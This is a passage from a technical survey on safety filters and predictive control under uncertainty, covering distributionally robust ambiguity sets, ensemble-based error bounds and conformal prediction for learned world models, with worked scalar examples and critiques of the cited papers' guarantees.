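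Their criticism of indirect feedback applies partly to their own scheme, because its feasibility proof also starts each problem from the previous prediction. The proof reuses the old plan's predicted moments, so it holds only if the matrices the planner used turn out to be correct within the horizon.

Teutsch and Leibold allow for errors in a model learned from data, and they assume sub-Gaussian noise. Their controller estimates a linear model from recorded inputs and outputs without measuring the noise. It divides the permitted risk equally between noise in the recorded data, which causes model error, and future noise. The margin for model error grows with the square root of the number of unknown parameters. This part of the risk concerns the data set, which the designer collects only once, so an unlucky set affects all later steps.

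The method still needs a known set that contains the true parameters and a feedback gain that stabilises every system in it. For their simulation, Teutsch and Leibold obtained this set by cutting off the Gaussian noise at two standard deviations while they collected the data. They then ran each controller 1,000 times for 30 steps, with a permitted risk of 10%.

- With the full margins, there were no violations, and the average cost was 2.3% above that of a controller with the exact model.
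- Without the margin for data errors, the average cost was 0.4% below it, but the share of violations exceeded 10% at some steps.
- With the full margins and no restarts from the measured state, the cost was 8.5% above it.

The margin for data errors is therefore necessary, but no violations occurred in 30,000 steps, which suggests that the margin is much larger than this system needs.

A scheme that treats bounded noise as sub-Gaussian also needs a wide margin, because a designer who knows only that $|w|\le0.1$ has to set the scale to 0.1. The 95% margin in the scalar example is then 0.314, whereas the robust tube for the same noise needs a margin of only 0.2 and holds with certainty.

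### When the assumed distribution is wrong

The methods make the following assumptions about the noise.

| Method | Mean | Variance | Dependence over time | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewing and colleagues | known | known | any, if the covariances are known | any with Chebyshev, or Gaussian |
| Discounted constraints | zero | known | independent | any |
| Köhler and Zeilinger | zero | upper bound | independent | any |
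| Knaup and Tsiotras | zero | known | independent | Gaussian |
| Teutsch and Leibold | zero | upper bound on the scale | independent | sub-Gaussian |

The scalar example shows what happens if one of these assumptions is false. The designer assumes independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05, and the table gives the probability that the deviation exceeds the margin. These probabilities ignore the actuator's limit.

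| Actual noise | Outside the Gaussian margin (0.113) | Outside the Chebyshev margin (0.258) |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 5% | below 0.001% |
| Standard deviation 0.06 | 10% | 0.02% |
| Standard deviation 0.1 | 33% | 2.5% |
| Correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring steps | 23% | 0.6% |
| Constant bias, drawn once with standard deviation 0.05 | 26% | 1.0% |
| Mean of 0.05 instead of zero | 41% | 0.3% |
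| True slope 1.25, plan held at 0.887 | 40% | 0.4% |

An error of 20% in the standard deviation already doubles the risk. Correlation raises it more, even though each disturbance has the assumed distribution, because successive errors push in the same direction and the feedback removes only half of the deviation at each step. The Chebyshev margin keeps the probability below 5% in every row because it is wide, not because its theorem applies. With a standard deviation of 0.1, for instance, the theorem guarantees only 80%.

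If the designer knows how the noise is correlated over time, Hewing and colleagues' method can account for it. They compute the covariance of the whole deviation sequence from the covariance of the whole noise sequence, and in the scalar example the Gaussian margin grows to 0.184. They demonstrate the method on a simulated four-room building where the outside temperature changes slowly. Because the margins vary over time, the controller is less cautious than one with a fixed bound. Teutsch and Leibold leave correlated sub-Gaussian noise to future work.

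The last three rows matter most for learned models. A learned model's error at a given state and action is the same on every visit, so it behaves like a bias rather than independent noise. The error also depends on the state and hence on the plan, which invalidates the cancellation in the second step of the indirect-feedback proof. A low average error on test data doesn't guarantee a low average error in operation, because positive errors in one region can offset negative ones in another, and the machine may stay in only one of them. A designer should therefore use a distribution only for the noise and a bounded set for the model error, as the 2019 probabilistic certification scheme by Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues does.

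## Distributionally robust predictive control with ambiguity sets

In the scalar example, an error of 20% in the assumed standard deviation doubled the risk of leaving the Gaussian margin. An estimate from a few dozen samples can easily be that far off. Distributionally robust control replaces the single assumed distribution with an ambiguity set, a set of probability distributions, and requires the constraint to hold for every distribution in it. The proof then assumes only that the true distribution lies in the set.

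McAllister and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control*, point out that the method reduces to stochastic predictive control when the ambiguity set contains one distribution, and to robust predictive control when it contains every distribution on a disturbance set $W$.

### Moment sets and Wasserstein balls

The simplest ambiguity set fixes the mean and covariance but not the shape of the distribution. The Chebyshev margin from the previous section already covers this set, but it does not protect against errors in the mean or covariance.

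A confidence region for the estimated moments does. Delage and Ye's version, from 2010, contains every distribution whose mean $m$ and spread around the estimated mean $\hat\mu$ satisfy

$$(m-\hat\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(m-\hat\mu)\le\gamma_1,\qquad \mathbb E\big[(w-\hat\mu)(w-\hat\mu)^\top\big]\preceq\gamma_2\hat\Sigma .$$

The designer chooses $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ according to how much data went into the estimates $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$. Sun, Cescon and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets*, use a single radius instead. Their set contains every distribution whose mean and covariance lie within a given Gelbrich distance of the nominal ones. For one variable, this distance is

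$$\sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2}.$$

If the nominal distribution has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, an ambiguity set of radius 0.01 allows a standard deviation of up to 0.06 or a mean of up to 0.01, but not both at once.

A Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is centred on the distribution that gives each of the $n$ observed samples probability $1/n$. It contains every distribution that can be produced from this one by moving probability mass an average distance of at most $\varepsilon$, where the average is over all the mass, including any that stays put. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that turns one into the other. Shifting all the noise by 0.01 gives a distance of 0.01, and so does moving 5% of the mass by 0.2. Moving one step in 100,000 from zero to a gust of 0.15 gives a distance of only 0.0000015,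 so even a very small ball includes distributions with rare gusts that a short record missed.

Some distances between distributions are unsuitable for building an ambiguity set from samples. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) shows that a Kullback-Leibler divergence ball around the samples contains only distributions that give positive probability to each observed value. Noise with a density gives zero probability to any single value, so no such ball, however large, contains the true distribution.

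### How the worst case becomes a solvable program

A set usually contains infinitely many distributions, and the filter can't check them one by one. Most methods first replace the chance constraint with one on the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which for continuous noise is the average of the worst fraction $q$ of outcomes. For a loss $Y$ that is positive when the constraint fails,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(Y)=\inf_\tau\Big\{\tau+\frac1q\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,Y-\tau)\big]\Big\}.$$

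If this is at most zero, the probability of a violation is at most $q$. The constraint is stricter than a chance constraint because it also limits the size of violations, and it is easier to optimise because it is convex.

For the Gelbrich set, the worst case has a closed form. To satisfy one linear constraint, the plan must keep the margin

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}\;\sigma_e+\frac{\varepsilon_e}{\sqrt q},$$

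where $\sigma_e$ is the nominal standard deviation of the deviation from the plan in the constrained direction, and $\varepsilon_e$ is the radius accumulated over time. In the scalar example with gain $-0.7$, each step halves the effect of earlier errors, so a one-step radius $\varepsilon$ accumulates to $\varepsilon(1+0.5+0.25+\dots)=2\varepsilon$. The table shows the result for $q=0.05$ at each limit separately, with a risk constraint on the input as well.

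| One-step radius | State margin | Input reserved for corrections | Furthest state at which the plan can stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.252 | 0.176 | 0.62 |
| 0.005 | 0.296 | 0.207 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.341 | 0.239 | 0.31 |
| 0.02 | 0.431 | 0.301 | none |

A radius of 0.02 already uses up the whole input. Part of this caution comes from propagating the radii by adding them up step by step. For a radius of 0.01, a direct search over the permitted means and variances gives a margin of 0.306, so the step-by-step addition accounts for about 40% of the added margin.

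Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn turn the search over distributions in a Wasserstein ball into a finite problem. For a loss $\ell$ and samples $\hat w_1,\dots,\hat w_n$, the derivation has four steps.

1. Any distribution in the ball comes from spreading out the mass $1/n$ of each sample, with a total transport cost of at most $\varepsilon$.
2. Replace the limit on the total cost with a price $\lambda$ per unit of transport.
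3. At a fixed price, the samples no longer compete for the same budget. The worst case moves each one to wherever the loss, minus the cost of getting there, is largest. This gives
$$\sup_{Q}\ \mathbb E_Q[\ell(w)]=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\ \lambda\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_w\big(\ell(w)-\lambda\|w-\hat w_i\|\big).$$
4. If $\ell$ is the largest of finitely many linear functions, as it is for CVaR with linear constraints, the inner maximum turns into a few convex constraints per sample.

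Without a limit on the size of the noise, the worst-case CVaR of a single variable is its CVaR on the samples plus $\varepsilon/q$. At $q=0.05$ the added term is twenty times the ball's radius, because the worst-case distribution is shifted from the samples only in the worst 5% of outcomes. In the scalar example, the accumulated radius is again $2\varepsilon$, so the plan needs an extra margin of $40\varepsilon$.

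### The radius that data can guarantee

The designer now needs a radius large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive one from a concentration inequality that Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, proved. For $n$ samples of a $d$-dimensional disturbance, with $n$ large enough and $d\ne2$, the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\beta$ if its radius is

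$$\varepsilon_n=\left(\frac{\ln(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max(d,2)} .$$

The samples must be independent draws from the distribution the noise will have in operation. That distribution must also have light tails, meaning that $A=\mathbb E[\exp(\|w\|^a)]$ is finite for some $a>1$. Bounded noise satisfies this. But the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $a$ and $A$, so the designer needs an upper bound on $A$, which can come from a physical limit on the noise but not from a finite record alone.

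The confidence $1-\beta$ concerns only whether the ball contains the true distribution. Even if it does, each constraint may still fail with probability up to $q$ at each step.

In $d > 2$ dimensions, the radius shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$. For a machine with six disturbance components, halving the radius takes $2^6=64$ times as much data. If 1,000 samples guaranteed a radius of 0.1, a radius of 0.025 would take about 4.1 million samples, or 4.7 days of recording at ten steps a second. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) establishes that the distance between the samples and a $d$-dimensional distribution does shrink at this rate, so the slow rate is not a weakness of the proof.

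Even a one-dimensional problem can require many samples. For noise between −0.1 and 0.1, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error of an empirical distribution function, guarantees a radius of 0.0086 from 1,000 samples at 95% confidence. The extra margin in the scalar example is then 0.34, whereas the robust tube for the same noise needs a total margin of 0.2 and no samples. Reducing the extra margin to 0.1 takes about 11,800 samples.

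### Tuning the radius

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using the guaranteed radius in practice because it is larger than necessary. Its constants come from a worst-case proof. If the noise above is uniform, the average distance between 1,000 samples and the true distribution is only about 0.002. The formula also does not use the sampled values, and a bound on the cost of one decision can be correct even if the true distribution lies outside the ball. They recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation, which fits the decision to part of the data and tests it on the rest, or by bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on random resamples.

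They tested this on a simulated investment problem with ten assets, repeating each test on 200 simulated data sets. The decision minimised a combination of the average loss and the average of the worst 20% of losses. The best radius shrank roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, far faster than the theoretical $n^{-1/10}$. With ten times as much data, the radius shrinks by 68% at the $n^{-1/2}$ rate and by 21% at the theoretical rate.

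However, the radius that performed best did not give a reliable bound. As the radius grew, performance improved while the calculated cost bound was still wrong in a noticeable share of data sets, and performance declined once the bound was almost always right. A designer who tunes for performance will therefore tend to pick a radius at which the bound sometimes fails. Tuning for reliability by bootstrapping, with targets of 75% and 90%, produced bounds that held more often than required. This is encouraging, but it comes from one simulated market and is not a theorem.

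Tuning a safety filter's radius by cross-validation accounts only for sampling error, because the validation data come from the same record as the training data. If next winter's wind differs from the wind in the record, the filter needs a larger radius, and the data do not show how much larger.

### Recursive feasibility

*Wasserstein Tube MPC with Exact Uncertainty Propagation* (Aolaritei, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) combines a Wasserstein ball with tube MPC. The system is linear and known, the noise is independent and confined to a known bounded set, and each plan starts at the measured state. As with ordinary chance constraints, the risk constraint alone doesn't ensure recursive feasibility.

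They repair this by also requiring that the constraints of the shifted plan hold for any noise in the bounded set, which enlarges the margins. In the scalar example, suppose the noise never exceeds 0.1 and the distributionally robust margin for the first predicted step is 0.08. The second step must then keep a margin of at least $0.08+0.05$, since the feedback halves an error of 0.1. The margins for later steps grow towards at least 0.18, compared with 0.2 for the robust tube. More data can reduce the 0.08, but not the 0.1 added to it for the feasibility proof.

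Their experiments used a system with two state variables, a permitted risk of 20% and uniform noise of up to 0.15 in each variable. The controller had 10, 20 or 50 recorded noise sequences of ten steps, and the radius ranged from 0 to 1. They ran each setting 100 times for 15 steps. Larger radii and more samples both reduced violations, but the radius had the larger effect. The controller performed better on the control objective than robust tube MPC, which never violated a constraint. These results support tuning the radius when data are scarce, because the general guaranteed radius shrinks very slowly as data are added. A ten-step sequence of two variables has 20 dimensions, so halving that radius would take about a million times as many sequences. But the tested controllers left out the extra tightening, so the experiments don't test the version with the feasibility proof.

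Sun and colleagues do not need to assume bounded noise because indirect feedback keeps the problem feasible, as in the previous section. Their margins guarantee that the risk constraints hold for every distribution in the Gelbrich set. As before, the guarantee is an average over all runs from the start. Sun and colleagues also treat the actuator's limits as risk constraints, whereas Aolaritei and colleagues enforce them at every step.

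According to Sun and colleagues, Mark and Liu had earlier combined indirect feedback with a Wasserstein ball but kept the problem feasible by softening the risk constraint. Their later scheme estimates the radius of a moment set from data and lets the plan start from a state between the measured one and the previously planned one.

Some distributionally robust controllers use the ambiguity set only in the cost. McAllister and Mohajerin Esfahani, for example, enforce all constraints robustly over a bounded disturbance set. They prove that, with a common choice of terminal cost, the long-run average cost is the same for every ambiguity set, so the set then affects neither safety nor long-run performance. They also describe related work in which Van Parys and co-authors solve problems with no input limits and a distributionally robust chance constraint on the state, and Coppens and Patrinos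 optimise the feedback together with the plan for a broad class of ambiguity sets.

### Sets that change during operation

A controller can add each new measurement of the noise to its data and update the ambiguity set. *Collaborative-Online-Learning-Enabled Distributionally Robust Motion Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) does this for moving obstacles. It learns several typical modes of motion, builds a moment set for each and combines the sets according to the modes' estimated frequencies. With one mode, the result is Delage and Ye's set. Separate modes help when an obstacle may turn either left or right, because a single mean would place it between the two paths.

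If an update shrinks the ambiguity set, the margins shrink and the old plan remains valid. An update that enlarges or moves the set can leave the filter without a plan. In the scalar example, a filter with a Gelbrich radius of 0.005 can keep its planned state at 0.46. If new data raise the radius to 0.01, the plan has only 0.061 of the input left, but holding the state there takes 0.092. The planned state then drifts outwards, and no plan leads back to the terminal set.

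Frequent updates also make it more likely that the set will miss the true distribution at least once. To limit the total risk, the designer can raise the confidence level as data accumulate. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest a failure probability of $\beta_n=e^{-\sqrt n}$ for a related purpose. With this choice, the failure probabilities from the hundredth sample onwards add up to only about 0.1%, but the higher confidence makes each radius larger.

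### A quadrotor flying into a corner

Sun and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated quadrotor that flies towards the corner between a wall and the floor while a steady wind pushes it towards both. The linear model has six state variables. The permitted risk was 20% for each constraint, and the one-step radius was about 14% of the noise's overall nominal size. They varied how far the true mean and covariance lay from the nominal ones, up to 1.5 times the radius, and tried four distribution shapes. They ran 2,000 eight-second simulations of each combination.

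The table shows the case where the true moments lie on the edge of the set and the noise has heavier tails than a Gaussian. A positive CVaR means the controller exceeded the risk limit.

| How the controller sets its margins | Worst CVaR | Highest share of runs in violation | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal moments only | +0.013 | 14% | 0 |
| Nominal moments with enlarged covariance | +0.001 | 9.2% | 0.7% |
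| Gelbrich set | −0.065 | 0.45% | 17.4% |
| Wasserstein ball of the same radius | −0.042 | 1.2% | 14.6% |
| True moments, known in advance | −0.012 | 3.2% | 1.1% |

The Gelbrich controller stayed within the limit in every test, even when the true moments lay outside its ambiguity set. The shape of the noise made little difference. Enlarging the covariance was not enough because the wind shifts the mean.

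The controller with nominal moments failed only by the stricter measure, since its 14% violation rate is within the 20% that the chance constraint permits. The last row shows that much of the added cost of robustness comes from not knowing the moments. A controller that knew them could meet the limit at a cost about 1% above the nominal design's.

The Gelbrich controller stayed 0.45 m from the wall, compared with 0.10 m for the nominal one. Most of this difference arises because the feedback corrects position errors slowly, so the radius grows to about 27 times its one-step value, whereas in the scalar example it only doubled. Sun and colleagues set the radius by hand and generated the true disturbances relative to it. The experiment therefore supports the theorem and the size of its safety margin, but it doesn't test whether a designer could obtain the radius from data.

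### Shifted noise and wrong models

An ambiguity set suits noise that differs somewhat from the recorded noise, such as stronger or more frequent gusts. A learned model's error is a different problem because it depends on the state and action. Aolaritei and colleagues leave model uncertainty to future work, and Sun and colleagues' proof requires disturbances that are independent and have the same distribution at every step.

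A constant bias meets that condition because it only shifts the mean, but covering it with an ambiguity set adds more margin than necessary. The table compares the extra margin for a bias of up to 0.05 in the scalar example, at $q=0.05$.

| Treatment of the bias | Extra margin |
|---|---|
| Bounded error set | 0.1 |
| Gelbrich set of radius 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Wasserstein ball of radius 0.05 | 2 |

The Wasserstein ball is twenty times as conservative as the bounded set because it also includes distributions in which a few outcomes shift very far, which a bounded bias can't cause. This is another reason to represent model error with a bounded set and use distributions only for the noise.

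A slope error violates the condition because it makes the deviation depend on the planned state. If the true slope is 1.25 and the model uses 1.2, residuals recorded within $|x|\le0.3$ have a bias of at most 0.015, but the bias at $x=0.8$ is 0.04, so an ambiguity ball built around the recorded residuals may not contain the distribution at 0.8. The same dependence undermines methods that learn the whole tube. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) builds its ambiguity sets from samples of the state and bounds how they grow over time, but it assumes that the deviation evolves independently of the planned path.

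To cover such errors, the ambiguity set has to depend on the state. *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (2026) starts from a bound on how much worse a learned distribution predicts than the best possible one, averaged over all situations. The paper uses this bound to construct a set for the joint distribution of situations and outcomes, and then a set for the distribution of outcomes in a given situation. The second step is difficult because the average divergence can be small even if the divergence in a rare situation is large. If the average is at most 0.01, the divergence could still be 1 in a situation that occurs 1% of the time.

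*DRO-EDL-MPC* (2025) builds its ambiguity set from the output of an evidential neural network. For each situation, the network predicts how plausible different means and variances are, and the set contains the Gaussians whose mean and variance lie in a rectangle to which the network assigns sufficient probability. The set adapts to the situation, but it contains the true distribution only if the network's uncertainty estimates are correct.

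*L1-DRAC* (2025) also questions whether the samples are available, since a running controller receives exactly one sample of the state's distribution at each moment, and that distribution changes over time. The paper uses an adaptive controller to counteract the uncertainty instead of estimating the ambiguity set from data. Under assumptions on the dynamics, the designer can then calculate in advance how far the true distribution can move from the nominal one. This bound gives the set's radius, which therefore depends on assumed limits on the dynamics, as it does for a robust tube, rather than on recorded noise.

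## Calibrated error bounds for neural network and latent world models

A neural network can learn the dynamics of a machine with many state variables from a large data set, but its predictions come with no error bound. Designers therefore add one after training, based on either the disagreement among several networks or the errors of one model on data it was not trained on.

### Ensembles and the certain set

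In a probabilistic ensemble, several networks learn the same dynamics from different random starting weights, and each predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The variances estimate the machine's noise. The spread of the means, called disagreement, stands in for model error, because the networks' predictions tend to be close where data are plentiful and to differ elsewhere.

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, build a predictive safety filter called UPSi on such an ensemble. For one state variable with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and disagreement variance $d^2$, the filter calculates

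$$G=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+d^2}.$$

The filter plans only through the certain set, which contains the states and actions where the average of $G$ over all state variables is at least a chosen threshold. Inside this set, the theorem assumes that the model's bias is negligible, so the tube has to cover only noise. Disagreement determines where the filter may plan but does not widen the margins.

This allows two kinds of mistake. With a threshold of 0.8 and noise of standard deviation 0.05, the certain set allows a disagreement of up to 0.025. Under the gain $-0.7$, a constant bias of that size would shift the scalar system by 0.05 from its plan, and the tube covers the shift only if the networks overestimate the noise. Errors shared by all the networks are worse, because if every network has learned a slope of 1.2 and the true slope is 1.25, the disagreement is zero and $G=1$ everywhere.

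UPSi treats linearisation more carefully by adding a margin, as SafeMPC does, for the error of replacing nonlinear dynamics with linear ones. If the slope of the true dynamics changes by at most $\ell$ per unit of state or action, and the tube has half-width $s$, this error is at most $\tfrac{\ell}{2}(s+|K|s)^2$ in one dimension. With $\ell=0.1$, $s=0.2$ and $K=-0.7$, the bound is about 0.006. The full formula has another term for noise that varies with the state. Constants such as $\ell$ describe the real machine, so the designer has to assume them.

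With these constants known, all 100,000 simulated runs of a cart balancing a pole stayed inside the tube. For the learning benchmarks, which included a drone with 12 state variables, Frauenknecht and colleagues dropped the linearisation term, the tracking feedback and the extra margin around the certain set. They say these simplifications break the formal guarantees. UPSi still caused fewer violations than an earlier ensemble filter that had no certain set, and the controllers learned about as well as they did without a filter. The benchmarks therefore support the certain set as a heuristic but do not test the theorem.

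In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) use the ensemble to train the filter itself. In simulated runs inside the learned model, the filter receives a reward of 1 for each step that is safe and has a prediction that is not too spread out. Otherwise it receives a large penalty and the run ends. The filter thus learns to avoid uncertain regions as it does failures, and new data enlarge the region it can use. They report at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than with leading methods, on the cart and on a simulated two-legged walker. But they decide whether the filter is ready by testing it in the learned model, so an error that all the networks share would go unnoticed in both training and testing.

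### Networks that agree and are wrong

A robot that sees through a camera receives images rather than a short list of state measurements. A latent world model uses an encoder to compress each image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how these numbers change in response to actions. UNISafe, a filter by Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, applies the ensemble idea to such models. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes UNISafe as treating a latent state as unsafe if the ensemble's disagreement there exceeds a calibrated threshold.

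In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) examined whether disagreement within an ensemble tracks prediction error in the recurrent state space model, a widely used type of latent model. They trained five models on each of four simulated control tasks, added ensembles of five networks that predict the next latent state, and predicted 50 steps ahead. They compared this with an ensemble that works on physical states. Starting from an unfamiliar state, the physical-state predictions became unstable, and disagreement rose along with the error. The latent predictions drifted back towards familiar latent states, and disagreement fell even though the predicted motion still differed from the real one.

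The scalar system shows why. Suppose the machine is at 0.9, but a long prediction has drifted to 0.3, where data are plentiful. With no action, all the networks predict 0.36 for the next step. They agree because that is correct for a machine at 0.3, but the real machine is at 0.9.

Berger and colleagues find that disagreement still reflects uncertainty about a single step, but a predictive filter relies on whole plans. When the familiar region also has high rewards, the model overestimates how well a plan will do. They show the drift mainly by projecting latent states onto two dimensions, and they call this evidence an observation rather than a definitive finding.

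### Split conformal prediction

Errors on held-out data measure the model against the machine itself rather than measuring networks against each other. Split conformal prediction turns these errors into an error bound. Each of $n$ held-out transitions gets a score $r_i$, such as the size of the prediction error, and $r_{n+1}$ is the score of a new transition. The method assumes that the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order.

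1. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$, ignoring ties.
2. It is at most the $k$-th smallest old score with probability $k/(n+1)$.
3. Choose $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$ and use the $k$-th smallest score as the bound $q$. The new score then stays within $q$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.
4. If $k$ is larger than $n$, there is no finite bound. The method therefore needs $n\ge 1/\delta-1$ scores.

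With 99 residuals and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is the 95th smallest residual. The argument doesn't require the network to be accurate or the errors to follow a particular distribution, although an inaccurate network gets a large bound.

The probability is an average over calibration sets and new transitions. With 99 independent residuals, the true coverage of the bound from any one calibration set varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The bound can fail on every transition of some rare kind as long as it holds often enough on the others, and the guarantee doesn't limit how far the error can exceed the bound.

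### Calibrated tubes in a latent space

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) combines conformal prediction with a tube in latent space. Its controller, SLS², plans directly from camera images. SLS² pursues the goal itself rather than filtering another controller's actions, but its safety constraints work the same way as a safety filter's. In the constrained tasks, the latent state consists of the encoder's output and the change in that output since the previous image, 10 or 24 numbers in total.

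1. Half of the calibration data determine a matrix $\Sigma(s,u)$ that describes the typical shape of the model error at latent state $s$ and action $u$.
2. Each error $e$ in the other half gets the score $e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e$. For a plan of $T$ steps with total failure probability $\delta$, the bound $q$ is the conformal one for a failure probability of $\delta/T$.
3. The ellipsoid of errors with a score of at most $q$ becomes the disturbance set.
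4. System level synthesis computes the plan, the feedback and the tube together.
5. The tube must stay on the safe side of a learned classifier and inside an ellipsoid that contains about 90% of the calibration states.

Theorem 1 states that the latent state stays inside the tube for all $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$. At each step, the error leaves its ellipsoid with probability at most $\delta/T$, so by the union bound all $T$ errors stay inside their ellipsoids with probability at least $1-\delta$. When they do, the latent state stays inside the tube by the usual tube argument.

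The theorem assumes that the score at each step of the run is exchangeable with the calibration scores. It also assumes that the disturbance set at the planned state contains the error set at the state the machine actually reaches. This second assumption holds automatically for two of the three constrained tasks, because $\Sigma$ is constant. For the third, a network supplies $\Sigma$, and the paper gives no check that the assumption holds.

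The theorem also assumes that the feedback works for the linearised latent model, but the latent model is nonlinear, and neither the proof nor the appendix includes a term for the difference. Suppose the scalar system had the model $1.2x+0.5x^2+u$, the plan stays at zero, the feedback gain is $-0.7$ and the errors are at most 0.1. The linearised tube has half-width 0.1 after one step and 0.15 after two. If both errors are exactly 0.1, the deviation after two steps is 0.155, so the state leaves the tube even though both errors are within the bound. Adding a term that bounds the curvature, as in UPSi, would fix this. Such a bound would be easier to obtain here because the latent model is a known network, but these bounds are often loose.

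The guarantee also covers only one plan of 5 or 10 steps, and the planning problem has no terminal set to ensure that another plan exists afterwards. The guarantee applies only to the latent state, so it does not cover mistakes by the safety classifier.

The appendix sets the conformal failure level to 0.1 for two tasks and 0.4 for the third, Rope, but doesn't say whether this level applies to a whole plan or to each step. If it applies to a whole plan, the theorem guarantees 90% for the first two tasks and 60% for Rope. If it applies to each step, the union bound guarantees nothing for a ten-step plan at either level, and only 50% for Reacher's five-step plans.

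Nath and colleagues tested SLS² in simulation, with 35 trials per constrained task. In Reacher, a two-joint arm must avoid a range of joint angles. In Cube, an arm must move a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 cm. In Rope, two arms must carry a rope over an obstacle. The table gives the share of trials without a violation.

| Controller | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100% | 94.3% | 100% |
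| Without tubes | 100% | 30.6% | 69.4% |
| Without tubes or limit to familiar states | 100% | 25.0% | 77.8% |
| No safety constraints | 0% | 0% | 54.3% |

The percentages for the two variants without tubes correspond to 36 trials rather than the stated 35, but this discrepancy is small compared with the differences in results. The margins clearly helped on Cube and Rope, but the trials bound the failure rate itself only loosely. At 95% confidence, 35 safe trials are compatible with a violation rate of up to 8%, and the two violations on Cube are compatible with a rate of up to 17%. The hardware experiments used the planner without its safety constraints, so they don't test the tubes.

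### The cost of a long run

Dividing the failure probability among the steps makes long guarantees expensive. For a total failure probability $\delta$ over $T$ steps, the method needs

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{T}{\delta}-1$$

calibration scores. With $\delta=0.05$, a run of 20 steps needs 399 scores. A run of 36,000 steps, one hour at ten steps per second, needs about 720,000, or 20 hours of recording. With this minimum number of scores, the error bound is simply the largest recorded error.

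The union bound is not the cause. If all the errors are independent draws from one distribution, there is a 95.2% chance that none of the 36,000 new errors exceeds the largest of the 720,000 old ones, which is barely above the guaranteed 95%.

The designer can instead treat a whole run as one data point and use its largest error as the score. Then 19 recorded runs are enough for a 95% guarantee on the next run of the same length. For hour-long runs, that still takes 19 hours of data, but errors within a run may now depend on each other, because only the runs have to be exchangeable.

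### Why a planner breaks exchangeability

Calibration data come from whatever controller collected them, but in operation the planner or filter uses the model to choose actions, so its choices depend on the model's errors.

Suppose a planner compares ten actions that are in fact equally good. Each prediction independently has a 5% chance of being too favourable by more than the error bound. The planner selects the action with the most favourable prediction, so the selected prediction exceeds the bound whenever any of the ten does, which has probability $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The 5% rate therefore holds for an action picked at random but not for the one the planner selects.

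The controller also determines which states the machine visits. On Cube, every run without safety constraints lifted the gripper too high, which Nath and colleagues attribute to the model's training. A controller that keeps the gripper low probably visits states that are less common in the calibration data. The limit to familiar states helps but can't restore exchangeability, because the controller may visit those states in different proportions than the calibration data does.

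Nath and colleagues argue that their calibration transitions resemble those encountered during planning because both come from similar tasks. This is plausible for a planner that imitates the expert, but less so for one that has to avoid an obstacle the expert ignored. They describe the calibration data as held out, but according to the appendix, the data come from the same expert rollouts used to train the model. If any transition was used for both training and calibration, its error would tend to be too small.

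Collecting new calibration data with the planner running doesn't solve the problem, because the new bound changes the planner's choices again. The same problem arises with fresh residuals from a safety filter.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès proposed a method in 2021 that needs no exchangeability. Adaptive conformal inference changes the error bound during operation according to how often it fails. The designer chooses a target miss rate $\alpha$ and a step size $\lambda$. At time $t$, the bound is the $(1-\alpha_t)$ quantile of the errors seen so far, and after each step

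$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which raises the bound, and a step without a miss raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01.

The guarantee follows from adding up these changes over $T$ steps, starting from $\alpha_1=\alpha$:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}m_t-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\lambda T}.$$

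When $\alpha_t$ falls to zero or below, the method uses an infinite bound, so a miss is impossible and $\alpha_t$ rises again. When $\alpha_t$ reaches 1, every step counts as a miss and $\alpha_t$ falls. Therefore $\alpha_t$ stays between $-\lambda$ and $1+\lambda$, and the observed miss rate differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\lambda)/(\lambda T)$.

This guarantee holds for any sequence of errors, even one that an adversary chooses. But it limits only the average number of misses, whereas a robust proof requires that there be none. The misses may all occur in a row as the machine approaches an obstacle. The method also sometimes relies on infinite bounds, which no filter can plan with.

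### A filter that responds to observed errors

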